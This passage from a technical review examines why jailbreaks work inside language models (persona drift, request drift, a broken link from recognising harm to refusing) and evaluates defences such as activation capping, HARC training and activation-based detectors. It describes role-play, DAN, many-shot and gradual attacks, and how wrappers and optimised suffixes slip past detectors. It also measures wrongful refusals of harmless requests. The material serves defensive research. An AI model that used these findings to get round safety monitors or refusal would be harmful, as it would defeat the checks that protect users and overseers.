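A retired burglar might see nothing wrong with a question about how to get into a neighbour's house. If a model represents itself as that burglar, it may represent the question as less harmful than it would as the assistant. The harmfulness reading would then fall, as in request drift, but the change of character would be the cause.

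Misjudging the request could also cause the change of character. For example, a model that mistakes a request for a passage from a crime novel may start to play a character from one. A role-play wrapper might also change both representations without either affecting the other.

### What each causal order predicts

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by restoring one reading and watching the other. The table assumes that a jailbreak has lowered both.

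| Causal order | Restore the persona reading | Restore the harmfulness reading |
|---|---|---|
| The new character judges the request leniently | Harmfulness reading recovers | Persona reading stays low |
| The innocent-looking request calls up the character | Harmfulness reading stays low | Persona reading recovers |
| The wrapper changes both separately | Harmfulness reading stays low | Persona reading stays low |

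The refusal rate alone may not distinguish the first two rows. If the burglar character prevents refusal only by making the request seem acceptable, restoring either reading brings refusal back. The same is true if the request's innocent appearance prevents refusal only by evoking the burglar character. The crossed experiment therefore has to record both readings and whether the model refuses after every edit.

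The order of the text also helps show whether the wrapper or the request introduced the character, because a request can't change the persona reading at earlier tokens. If the wrapper did, the reading should already be low just before the request, whereas if the request did, the reading should be normal there and fall afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that text can lead a model to take on a character without assigning it one. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted from the assistant character in emotional and philosophical conversations with no role prompt. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models up to 32 questions and answers with biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure. The more facts the prompt contained, the more the models took on that figure's identity. However, these facts were written in the first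 person, so they are a much stronger cue than one mildly worded request.

### Judgements that change with the character

Models judge harm differently when they play different characters. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli and Bernardelle (2025) had models classify harmful content while playing personas with different political views. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but some personas labelled content harmful more readily than others. On a politically targeted task, the personas tended to defend their own perspective and downplay harmfulness in opposing views.

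The effect appears across many models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models a standard moral questionnaire and measured how much each model's scores varied between personas. The most susceptible model's scores varied only 1.6 times as much as the least susceptible model's.

These studies measured only what the models wrote, which doesn't show whether their internal judgement of harm changed.

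*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* comes closer to measuring this inside the model. Its researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate how much it valued each task, and trained a linear probe to predict those values from its activations. They then paired 500 harmful tasks with benign tasks on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each one. On average, the probe scores for harmful tasks were 4.52 lower than for benign ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 higher with an evil persona.

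The wording of the conversation could explain part of this change. With a similar probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. A persona with no evil intent also reduced the difference in Gemma without reversing it.

The reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied reply. The difference shrank but kept its sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen-3.5-122B. The measurement at the end of the user's message matters more for jailbreaks because the model has not yet started to answer.

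The probe also measures preference, not harmfulness. An evil character may prefer a task because it is harmful, and a model has to distinguish harmful tasks from benign ones to reverse their ranking. So the reversal suggests that a new character can value the same request differently while the model still recognises the harm.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues followed a change of this kind turn by turn, looking at factual accuracy instead of harm. In one of their conversations, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma 3 27B had written neither, but the researchers replayed the scripts to it as though the model's replies were its own.

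After each turn, they added a yes/no question, supplied both possible answers and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They had estimated the factuality direction from general questions. With φ for the reading along that direction, the score for a set of questions is:

margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

Suppose the true answer to a question about chakras has a reading of 3 and the false answer −2, so the margin is 5. If the conversation changes the readings to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −3. The margin is negative because the false answer now has the higher reading, which cannot happen if both readings shift by the same amount.

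In each conversation, the margin became negative only for questions about that conversation's topic, and Gemma's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation, but it fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness.

The readings changed in a similar way when the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's messages nearly the same. In another script, two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, and the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side.

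One added turn in the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the readings for that topic part of the way back, but the margin did not become positive again.

The stories had a weaker effect. Each appeared as the model's reply to a user who had asked for a story. The readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious.

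### A new role or a new meaning for the direction?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play. They suggest that a model's representations reorganise to fit the role it is playing, without a more fundamental change in what it knows. The swings during the argument support this best, because a lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse whenever the speaker changed. The comparison with stories also fits, but the stories differed from the conversations in content and number of turns as well as in being fictional. A closer control would put the same claims about chakras into a story.

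Alternatively, the direction may no longer measure factual accuracy. In an ordinary prompt, the true answer usually also agrees with the rest of the text. A direction estimated from such prompts might partly track that agreement, and would then score the false answer higher once earlier turns in the conversation had affirmed it. Lampinen and colleagues raise a similar concern and warn against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning in a new context.

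Several other studies support this concern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the geometry of truth directions changed when statements followed a question asking whether they were correct, rather than appearing alone. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even text irrelevant to a statement's truth could substantially change a probe's reading of it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) points out that a probe's success in a new setting does not show whether the underlying geometry has stayed the same.

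To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues estimated a direction at the token just before the answer. With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions on that topic. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no conversation. The factuality direction was estimated at a different token, so the reversal after the chakra conversation is not direct evidence about what the factuality readings mean.

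The readings for general facts stayed stable, so the factuality direction had not failed completely. But the two interpretations are compatible, because the direction may have tracked the current speaker's view all along. The default assistant's view normally matches the truth, so the original questions could not show which of the two the direction tracked.

This possibility matters for harmfulness too. Lampinen and colleagues also estimated a direction for ethical answers, and it reversed when they told Gemma to give the opposite of its real answers. They did not repeat the test with an ethics direction designed to withstand that instruction, so it is unclear whether Gemma's representation of ethics changed or the original direction partly tracked which answer Gemma was supposed to give.

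### Whose viewpoint does a probe read?

A measurement along a direction might reflect any of three viewpoints. Suppose a prompt tells the model to play the burglar and mentions that the homeowner has asked someone to test the locks.

- What the model takes to be true may be that the prompt is a pretext for a burglary.
- What the current character would say may be that breaking in is harmless fun.
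- What the text implies is that the owner has given permission.

All three usually agree when the default assistant gets a plain request, so a direction estimated from plain requests could correlate with any of them, or with a mixture.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate the problem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They added a sentence to each review saying that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. Methods for finding knowledge in Chinchilla-70B's activations without labels detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations represented both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. They fell into two main groups according to her opinion, and each group divided again by sentiment.

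*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) also found that, in stories about what people know, probes could read both the main character's belief and that of an all-knowing observer from Mistral-7B's activations. The probes were generally more accurate for the observer. A model can therefore follow a character's mistaken belief and still keep track of the facts of the story.

The effect of the text's viewpoint should be tested separately. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factually correct answers from answers that are faithful to a passage in the prompt. A faithful answer repeats any error in the passage. A harmfulness reading could similarly reflect the false statement that the owner has given permission.

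von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether existing probes follow the assistant's view or the character's. They assigned 15 personas that deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, to three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each of about 100 questions per persona, they collected a false answer from the persona and a true one from the default assistant.

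The two answers came from different prompts, so a probe could have separated them just by detecting the persona prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt. With this change, many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to identify the false answers.

They also built three tests in which truth ran against something that usually goes with it:

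- In the likelihood test, earlier examples made the false answer more probable than the true one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model played someone who privately believed a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but did not have to say so.
- In the compliance test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three and performed best overall. This is good evidence that a model can represent what the assistant would believe while playing a character who denies it, and that a single direction can detect this. However, the tests used facts the models had learned well, and whether a request is harmful is often less clear-cut.

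Sturgeon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing false claims that historical figures would have believed with false claims on the same topics that those figures would have rejected. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the figures raised the truth readings for the believed claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The fine-tuned models defended those claims against a challenge only 14.2% of the time. Assigning the figures by prompt also changed the answers but had little effect on the truth readings.

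More intensive training had more effect. Training a character from a written description of its voice and outlook raised the readings by 0.12, and the models defended the claims 62.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to medicine, raised the readings for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that some training changes what a model treats as true, while ordinary role-play mostly changes what it says.

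These findings seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues read answers in the assistant's turn, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results after moving the claims to the assistant's turn, so position probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

A more likely reason is the text that came before the questions. The chakra conversation repeatedly endorsed the claims the questions tested, whereas the historical prompts mainly described a person, an era and a way of speaking. So the reversed readings may partly reflect what the conversation implied. The studies also used different models, and neither tested the other's prompts.

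### When a harmfulness direction follows the character

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful a request is by the assistant's standards and one for how strongly the current character objects to it. When the model plays the assistant, harmful requests are at (4, 4) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The difference between the two means, scaled to length one, is about (0.71, 0.71), and a harmful request's projection onto this direction is about 5.7.

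With the burglar, who objects to nothing, the same harmful request is at (4, 0) and its projection halves to 2.8, although the request is just as harmful by the assistant's standards. A harmless twin would not reveal the error, because it stays at (0, 0) with either character.

To avoid this, researchers could estimate the direction using two characters whose attitudes don't depend on harm, such as the burglar and a recluse who objects to every question. The harmful requests are then at (4, 0) and (4, 4), which average to (4, 2). The harmless ones are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), which average to (0, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which depends only on the assistant's standards.

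The harm signal remained strong in the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, but it could reflect either the assistant's view of the request or the character's. A threat analyst or a historian of security breaches would presumably agree with the assistant that the request describes something harmful. Repeating the measurement with a character who sees no harm in the request would be more informative.

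### Asking a second character

If a jailbroken model still has the assistant's view of the request internally, another character running on the same model might be able to report it. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained such a character, called an honest persona. It consists of a small set of extra weights that stay inactive while the main model answers. The researchers then switch these weights on, and the honest persona reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail.

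Dietz and colleagues tested the honest persona against jailbreaks in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, using an automated tool to search for attacks. They counted an attack on the review as successful if the main model gave harmful content and the honest persona approved it. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main model succeeded, but the researchers do not report how many of these produced harmful content. Even if all 30 did, the result would be consistent with the honest persona approving harmful content at a true rate of up to about 10%.

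When the tool targeted the honest persona directly, it found a successful attack after an average of four attempts. Most of these attacks used a role-play about hypnosis. With Qwen, none of 50 attempts succeeded when the review began with an added sentence saying that it was being jailbroken. Dietz and colleagues don't report whether this sentence also made the honest persona fail harmless answers. None of the variations they tried made Gemma harder to break.

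The 30 attempts suggest that a prompt can make the main model comply without removing the information needed to recognise the harm. They don't show that the main model recognised the harm while answering. The honest persona also reads the finished answer, where the harmful content may be obvious, so it could fail the answer without access to the main model's earlier judgement.

In another experiment, the honest persona did seem to use information that wasn't in the text. Dietz and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases and deny doing so. The persona identified 96.6% of the biased replies, while an ordinary Llama model that read the same replies identified 46.1%. But the altered model's weights encoded the biases, so the persona could have recognized them without detecting what the model represented during a particular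 reply.

Dietz and colleagues also tried to separate Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning from clues in the text by swapping the system prompts of biased and unbiased replies. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for an honest persona trained on Gemma's own replies, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's replies. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, but describe the estimate as approximate.

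The special training adds more uncertainty. Its examples included jailbreak attempts, malicious queries and unethical instructions, so the honest persona may have learned to look for signs of an attack in the prompt. In the more accurate version of the method, the extra weights are also active while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the honest persona doesn't work from the same activations that produced the answer. A useful control would be to have an ordinary copy of the model review the same jailbroken conversations. If it gave a failing grade to just as many harmful answers, the result would be weak evidence of what the jailbroken model had recognised.

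## Which defence fits which kind of drift?

Each explanation of a jailbreak suggests a different repair. If the model misjudges a burglary request because the request is set in a story, the model needs to get better at recognising disguised harm. If it answers as the burglar, it needs to be kept in its assistant character. If it recognises the harm as the assistant and answers anyway, training should make it refuse more reliably when it recognises harm.

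A developer can also block any prompt with a high harmfulness reading, whatever the model would have answered. This could stop jailbreaks that work through persona drift or a failed link, as long as the reading stays high. It is poorly suited to request drift, which lowers the reading.

| Defence | Request drift | Persona drift | Failed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of disguised harm | Should help | Little effect if the model already recognises the harm | Little effect |
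| Holding the model to the assistant | Little effect | Should help | Little effect |
| Stronger link from recognition to refusal | Little recognition to pass on | Helps unless the character still blocks refusal | Should help |
| Blocking prompts with a high harmfulness reading | Misses the attack | Helps if the reading stays high | Should help |

The invented readings from the crossed experiment show how a defence can fail to fit the kind of drift. Rewording the request left the persona reading at 10, so a cap that keeps the reading at 9 or above would not change the model's harmful answer. With the burglar instruction, the model still separated harmful from harmless requests by the full 7 points, so training it to recognise burglary better would add little.

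### Using the harmfulness reading as a detector

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness reading. It flags any request with a positive reading and needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages it uses. The model already computes the request's activations, so the detector needs no second model and gives its result before the reply begins.

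Latent Guard and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 were both tested on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. Of the prompts that used persuasion, Latent Guard flagged between 41.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard flagged between 0.0% and 17.8%. Of those that used fixed templates, Llama Guard flagged more only for Qwen2, where it flagged 91.4% and Latent Guard about half.

Latent Guard misses the persuasion prompts that have a harmless reading, which are also the best candidates for request drift. It therefore works best when the model represents a request as harmful internally but complies anyway. Llama Guard's lower rates suggest that the rewritten requests also look less harmful to a separate classifier, either because the harm is well disguised or because some of the requests are milder. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

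Latent Guard also had fewer false alarms than Llama Guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. It classified 100% of them as harmless for Llama-2, 78.5% for Llama-3 and 91.6% for Qwen2, compared with 84.4%, 50.0% and 50.0% for Llama Guard.

Detectors also need to be tested on harmless requests inside a role-play wrapper. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the detectors for two transformers flagged every benign prompt inside a jailbreak template when they were trained only on plain prompts, because they had learned to recognise the template instead of the harm. Adding wrapped benign prompts to the training data fixed this in every architecture, except at one site in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with another way of passing information between tokens. The detector at that site still flagged every wrapped benign prompt.

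The detector for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, made the opposite error. It flagged every harmful prompt in plain form but missed all of them inside a DAN wrapper. Attackers can also search for wording that lowers a detector's reading. In a transformer, a suffix optimised against the detector raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. In Falcon-Mamba, the detector still flagged all 100 attacked prompts.

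The obvious remedy is to include disguised requests in the examples that define harm. Chua and colleagues suggest this for CodeAttack, whose prompts have readings close to those of harmless prompts. This should help with known disguises, but it requires examples of each, and a new disguise could still get through.

Another option is to check the reply as the model writes it. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness reading rose during the reply in all three attacks they studied, including the two that had lowered it at the request. Monitoring the reply could therefore catch some request drift, but only after the answer has begun.

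Models may also still recognise harmful requests after an attack on their weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness readings hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that fine-tuned models largely lost the ability to judge harm when asked. But those models had also lost much of their general ability, so the amount or kind of training may explain the difference.

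### Capping the distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues' activation capping is the most direct defence against persona drift. It keeps the projection along the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum, whereas ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, even when the model is already behaving as the assistant.

To choose the minimum, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 replies from the default assistant and other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this percentile is also close to the default assistant's average projection.

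Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile if the percentile counts up from the lowest projection. The axis points towards the assistant, so the assistant's average should be higher than most other characters' averages, and a minimum at the 25th percentile would leave three quarters of all replies unchanged. The descriptions fit better if the percentile counts down from the assistant end. Either way, a minimum near the assistant's average means the cap will also alter some ordinary assistant activations, so tests of general ability are important.

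Capping a single layer had too little effect to be useful. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These are late layers, so capping them doesn't change how the earlier layers represent the request. If capping stops an attack, it does so without correcting any misjudgement of the request in those earlier layers.

With these settings, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The test used the same collection of persona jailbreaks as the steering experiments. Cutting those experiments' attack success rates by 60% would leave harmful answers to about 26% to 35% of the prompts. That is still far above the rate for the questions without a persona, which was at most 4.5%. The cap may have been too weak to restore the assistant fully, or the prompts may also work in ways that the cap does not affect.

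General ability did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. They chose the final settings based on the results of these tests and the jailbreak prompts, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic for new prompts.

A capped model can be safe without refusing. Like steering towards the assistant, capping can replace a harmful answer with a harmless one, as it did for some of Qwen's replies as the information broker. This is useful for questions that have a harmless answer, such as how to oppose a polluting business. It is harder when any useful answer would be harmful.

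The jailbreak test contained only persona prompts, so it cannot show how well capping works against rewritten requests or optimised suffixes. Capping could also affect legitimate fiction, because requests for a particular authorial voice tend to lower the projection that the cap acts on. None of the four ability tests measures the quality of role-play or creative writing, so they don't show whether it suffers.

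### Training harm recognition and refusal together

HARC, the training method proposed by Chua and colleagues, is meant to repair the link between recognition and refusal. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and trains them to produce high harmfulness and refusal readings on the same harmful prompts. For a prompt, the readings are cosines:

p_harm = cos(activation at the last request token, harmfulness direction)

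p_ref = cos(activation at the last template token, refusal direction)

For a harmful prompt, the coupling loss penalises each reading that is below a chosen margin *m*:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

For a harmless prompt, it penalises each reading above zero:

loss = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose the margin is 0.5. A harmful prompt with a harmfulness reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal reading. We would expect this pattern if the link between recognising harm and refusing had failed. If the readings are −0.1 and 0.4, the loss is 0.6 + 0.1, and most of it comes from the failure to recognise harm.

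HARC therefore trains recognition as well as refusal. The two terms are separate, so the formula doesn't make one reading depend on the other. But Chua and colleagues find that the harmfulness and refusal directions become more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B) and in the layers after them.

They apply the same loss to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the two reply directions. This lets the model still refuse if it failed to detect the harm in the request. Since training changes the activations, they recompute all the directions every 200 steps and blend 30% of each new direction into the old one.

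The training objective has two further terms. One trains the model to explicitly refuse harmful prompts. The other penalises changes to its predictions on harmless prompts, to preserve its general ability.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack columns give success rates on harmful requests, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. The DeepInception attack places the request inside nested fiction. RepBend, like circuit breakers, changes how a model represents harmful content.

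| Training | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Average | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusal examples only | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.7% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| RepBend | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 7.8% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

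HARC lowered the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B, and average general ability scores stayed about the same. But ordinary training on refusal examples from the same data achieved about four fifths of the improvement in Llama. HARC's clearer advantage is that the models trained with it refused far fewer harmless prompts than those given ordinary refusal training. This comparison can't show that the coupling loss was responsible, because HARC also includes a term that preserves predictions on harmless prompts.

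The results for individual attacks only partly support matching a defence to a cause. PAIR had looked like request drift, yet HARC cut its success rate from 47.0% to 6.0%. The training may have improved recognition, or the model may have recognised the harm early in its reply.

CodeAttack fits the expected mismatch better, since the model hardly registers the harm in the attack's prompts and HARC lowered the attack's success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the coupling loss, which they say gives almost no training signal when an activation is nearly at right angles to the directions. The formula implies the opposite, because a small change along a direction raises a cosine most when the cosine is near zero. For the direction (1, 0), moving an activation from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1) raises the cosine by about 0.10, while the same step from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9,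 0.6) raises it by only 0.03. More likely, the training prompts did not include this kind of disguise, so the training did not generalise to it.

Adding preference training, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, lowered CodeAttack's success rate against Llama to 6.0% and the average attack success rate to 1.5%. In Qwen, it raised the average from 13.3% to 26.0%, so the combination doesn't reliably improve the defence.

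HARC's effect on persona drift is less clear. The low attack success rate for DeepInception is encouraging, but that attack may work through fiction without changing the model's character. After training, successful DAN prompts had readings close to those of ordinary harmful prompts, but the main results include no attack success rate for DAN. If a persona blocks refusal after the trained layers, a stronger refusal signal may still not change the answer.

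The new link is also fragile if an attacker can alter the weights. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples broke it. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against prompts designed to defeat it.

### Changing persona and refusal together

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* offers the most direct comparison of persona and refusal defences on the same attacks. The table repeats its attack success rates for role-play on Falcon-Mamba-7B and adds those for a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B.

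| Edit | Falcon-Mamba, role-play | Mistral, stronger persona attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Amplify refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Combining the edits matters even more in Mistral, where they lowered attack success by 1 and 20 percentage points separately but by 92 together. The two directions must therefore interact before the model answers.

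In another version of the experiment, which amplified refusal at several layers, 169 of Falcon-Mamba's 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before the edit. But 28 replies then explicitly switched to complying, and a judge found 30.0% of all the replies harmful. The paper's explanation is that the edit starts a refusal, but the persona in the prompt pulls the rest of the reply back towards the harmful answer. Amplifying refusal further produced repetitive, broken text.

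This explanation depends on what the persona direction represents. The researchers defined it as whatever the role-play wrapper adds to the activations of a harmful prompt, which includes the effects of the scenario, the instructions and the wrapper's length as well as any change of character. Suppressing it therefore doesn't test persona drift alone, and the combined result could mean that refusal needs protection from the whole wrapper.

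The small effect of suppression alone is not good evidence against persona drift either. If removing the direction had undone the wrapper completely, attack success on Falcon-Mamba should have fallen to about 10.5%, the rate for plain harmful prompts. It stayed at 79.5%, so much of the wrapper's effect must have survived the edit.

The combined method also worked unevenly across models and attacks. In Mistral, it almost stopped the stronger persona attack, but the ordinary role-play attack still succeeded about half the time. The two tests suppressed the persona in different ways, and the 5.0% figure comes from a single run. The method did not transfer to RWKV-6 or Zamba2. In another test of Mistral, amplifying refusal without suppressing the persona raised the role-play attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.

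Where researchers measure the directions also matters. For the stronger attack in Mistral, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was 0.76 in the residual stream but −0.02 in the attention output, before the layer adds it to that stream. If an edit adds a push along the refusal direction and then removes the persona projection, the share of the push that remains along the refusal direction is:

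1 − cosine²

Only 42% of the push remains when the cosine is 0.76, compared with almost all of it when the cosine is −0.02. The combined edit lowered attack success to 5.0% at the attention output but left it at 100.0% in the residual stream. The overlap can explain part of that failure. Strong pushes along directions taken from the residual stream also often made the text incoherent, which is another likely reason.

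### The cost to benign requests

A defence that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones. The scenario edits by Chowdhury and colleagues had this effect, especially in Gemma-2-9B. Its refusal rate for benign requests rose by 87.4 percentage points, while the average rise for harmful requests was 74.6 points without a persona in the prompt and 79.9 with one. In Gemma, at least, the edit seems to have restored refusal but not the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues present these edits as tests of causes and do not recommend them as a defence.

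A detector can limit an edit's side effects by applying the edit only when a prompt looks harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that amplifying refusal on every prompt made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86.0% of harmless but alarmingly worded requests. Amplifying it only on prompts that a detector flagged reduced this to 12.0%, the same as with no defence.

That result is favourable partly because the researchers had trained the detector on prompts of this kind. On a harder collection of harmless requests, the detector wrongly flagged 21%, and the refusal rate rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. Replacing the activation edit with a fixed refusal message gave a refusal rate of 47.5% and the same protection against the attack. The detector therefore accounts for most of the safety and most of the extra refusals, and editing the activations adds little as a practical defence.

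Even a small false-alarm rate matters when most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.

Capping partly avoids this problem because it can lead to a harmless answer instead of a refusal. But Lu and colleagues did not test for wrongly refused requests in their four measures of ability, so capping can't be compared directly with HARC on this point.

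### Defences against long attacks

Chen and colleagues propose to counter many-shot attacks with a single demonstration of safe behaviour, which requires no change to the model's weights.

The paper's own explanation of many-shot attacks does not make it obvious why one safe demonstration should be enough. In its approximation, the shift in activations is an average over the examples. If a prompt contains 16 harmful examples and one safe example that shifts activations equally in the opposite direction, the average is (16 − 1) / 17, or 88% of the original shift. For the defence to work well, the safe example would need more influence than each harmful one, perhaps because it is closer to the final request or because it revives a habit that safety training has already strengthened.

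A safe demonstration should have more effect if the model treats examples as evidence about the speaker. In the earlier illustration, 15 harmful examples raised the odds of a compliant character to about 33 to 1. If that character is 1,000 times less likely than the assistant to refuse, one refusal lowers the odds to about 0.03 to 1, a probability of 3%. But each further harmful example doubles the odds, so ten more would cancel the refusal's effect. Under this explanation, an attacker could overcome a single demonstration with a longer prompt, unless the defence places more demonstrations throughout it.

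If a refusal in the conversation stopped many-shot attacks, we still would not know why the attacks work. The refusal could remind the model which character it plays, or it could show the model that such requests are still unacceptable in this conversation.

Gradual attacks create a different problem, because every message may look unlike the harmful prompts a defence was trained on. In the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, circuit breakers stopped nearly all unfamiliar single-turn attacks but fewer than half of the automated Crescendo attacks. If earlier turns lead the model to represent a harmful reply as benign, a defence triggered by the usual representation of harm may never activate.

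Adding length to a prompt does not necessarily defeat a detector. The Falcon-Mamba detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* still flagged harmful prompts after the researchers appended 256 other sentences. But those prompts contained an explicit harmful request, whereas a gradual attack may end with a question that makes sense only in the context of earlier turns.

The threshold may also need to change over a conversation. A fixed threshold will miss attacks if long conversations lower the readings for both harmful and benign requests, a possibility that Husieva and Alvarez's results don't rule out. Developers could instead set the threshold using benign conversations of similar length and subject. If the model misjudges the final request, that would not help, and the training data would need to include whole gradual attacks.

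HARC has the same weakness in principle. Chua and colleagues took their harmful training prompts from the public circuit-breaker data, and none of the attacks in their main results builds up over several turns, as Crescendo does. The loss on the reply could help, but only if the harm becomes clear there and the model recognises it within the conversation.

Capping does not depend on recognising harm, so it could work against a gradual attack that changes the character early. But in the insider-trading conversation, Qwen sometimes complied even after its projection had returned to the assistant's range, and a cap switched on only then would have had little to correct. A cap applied from the first turn could stop the harmful replies that later questions build on.
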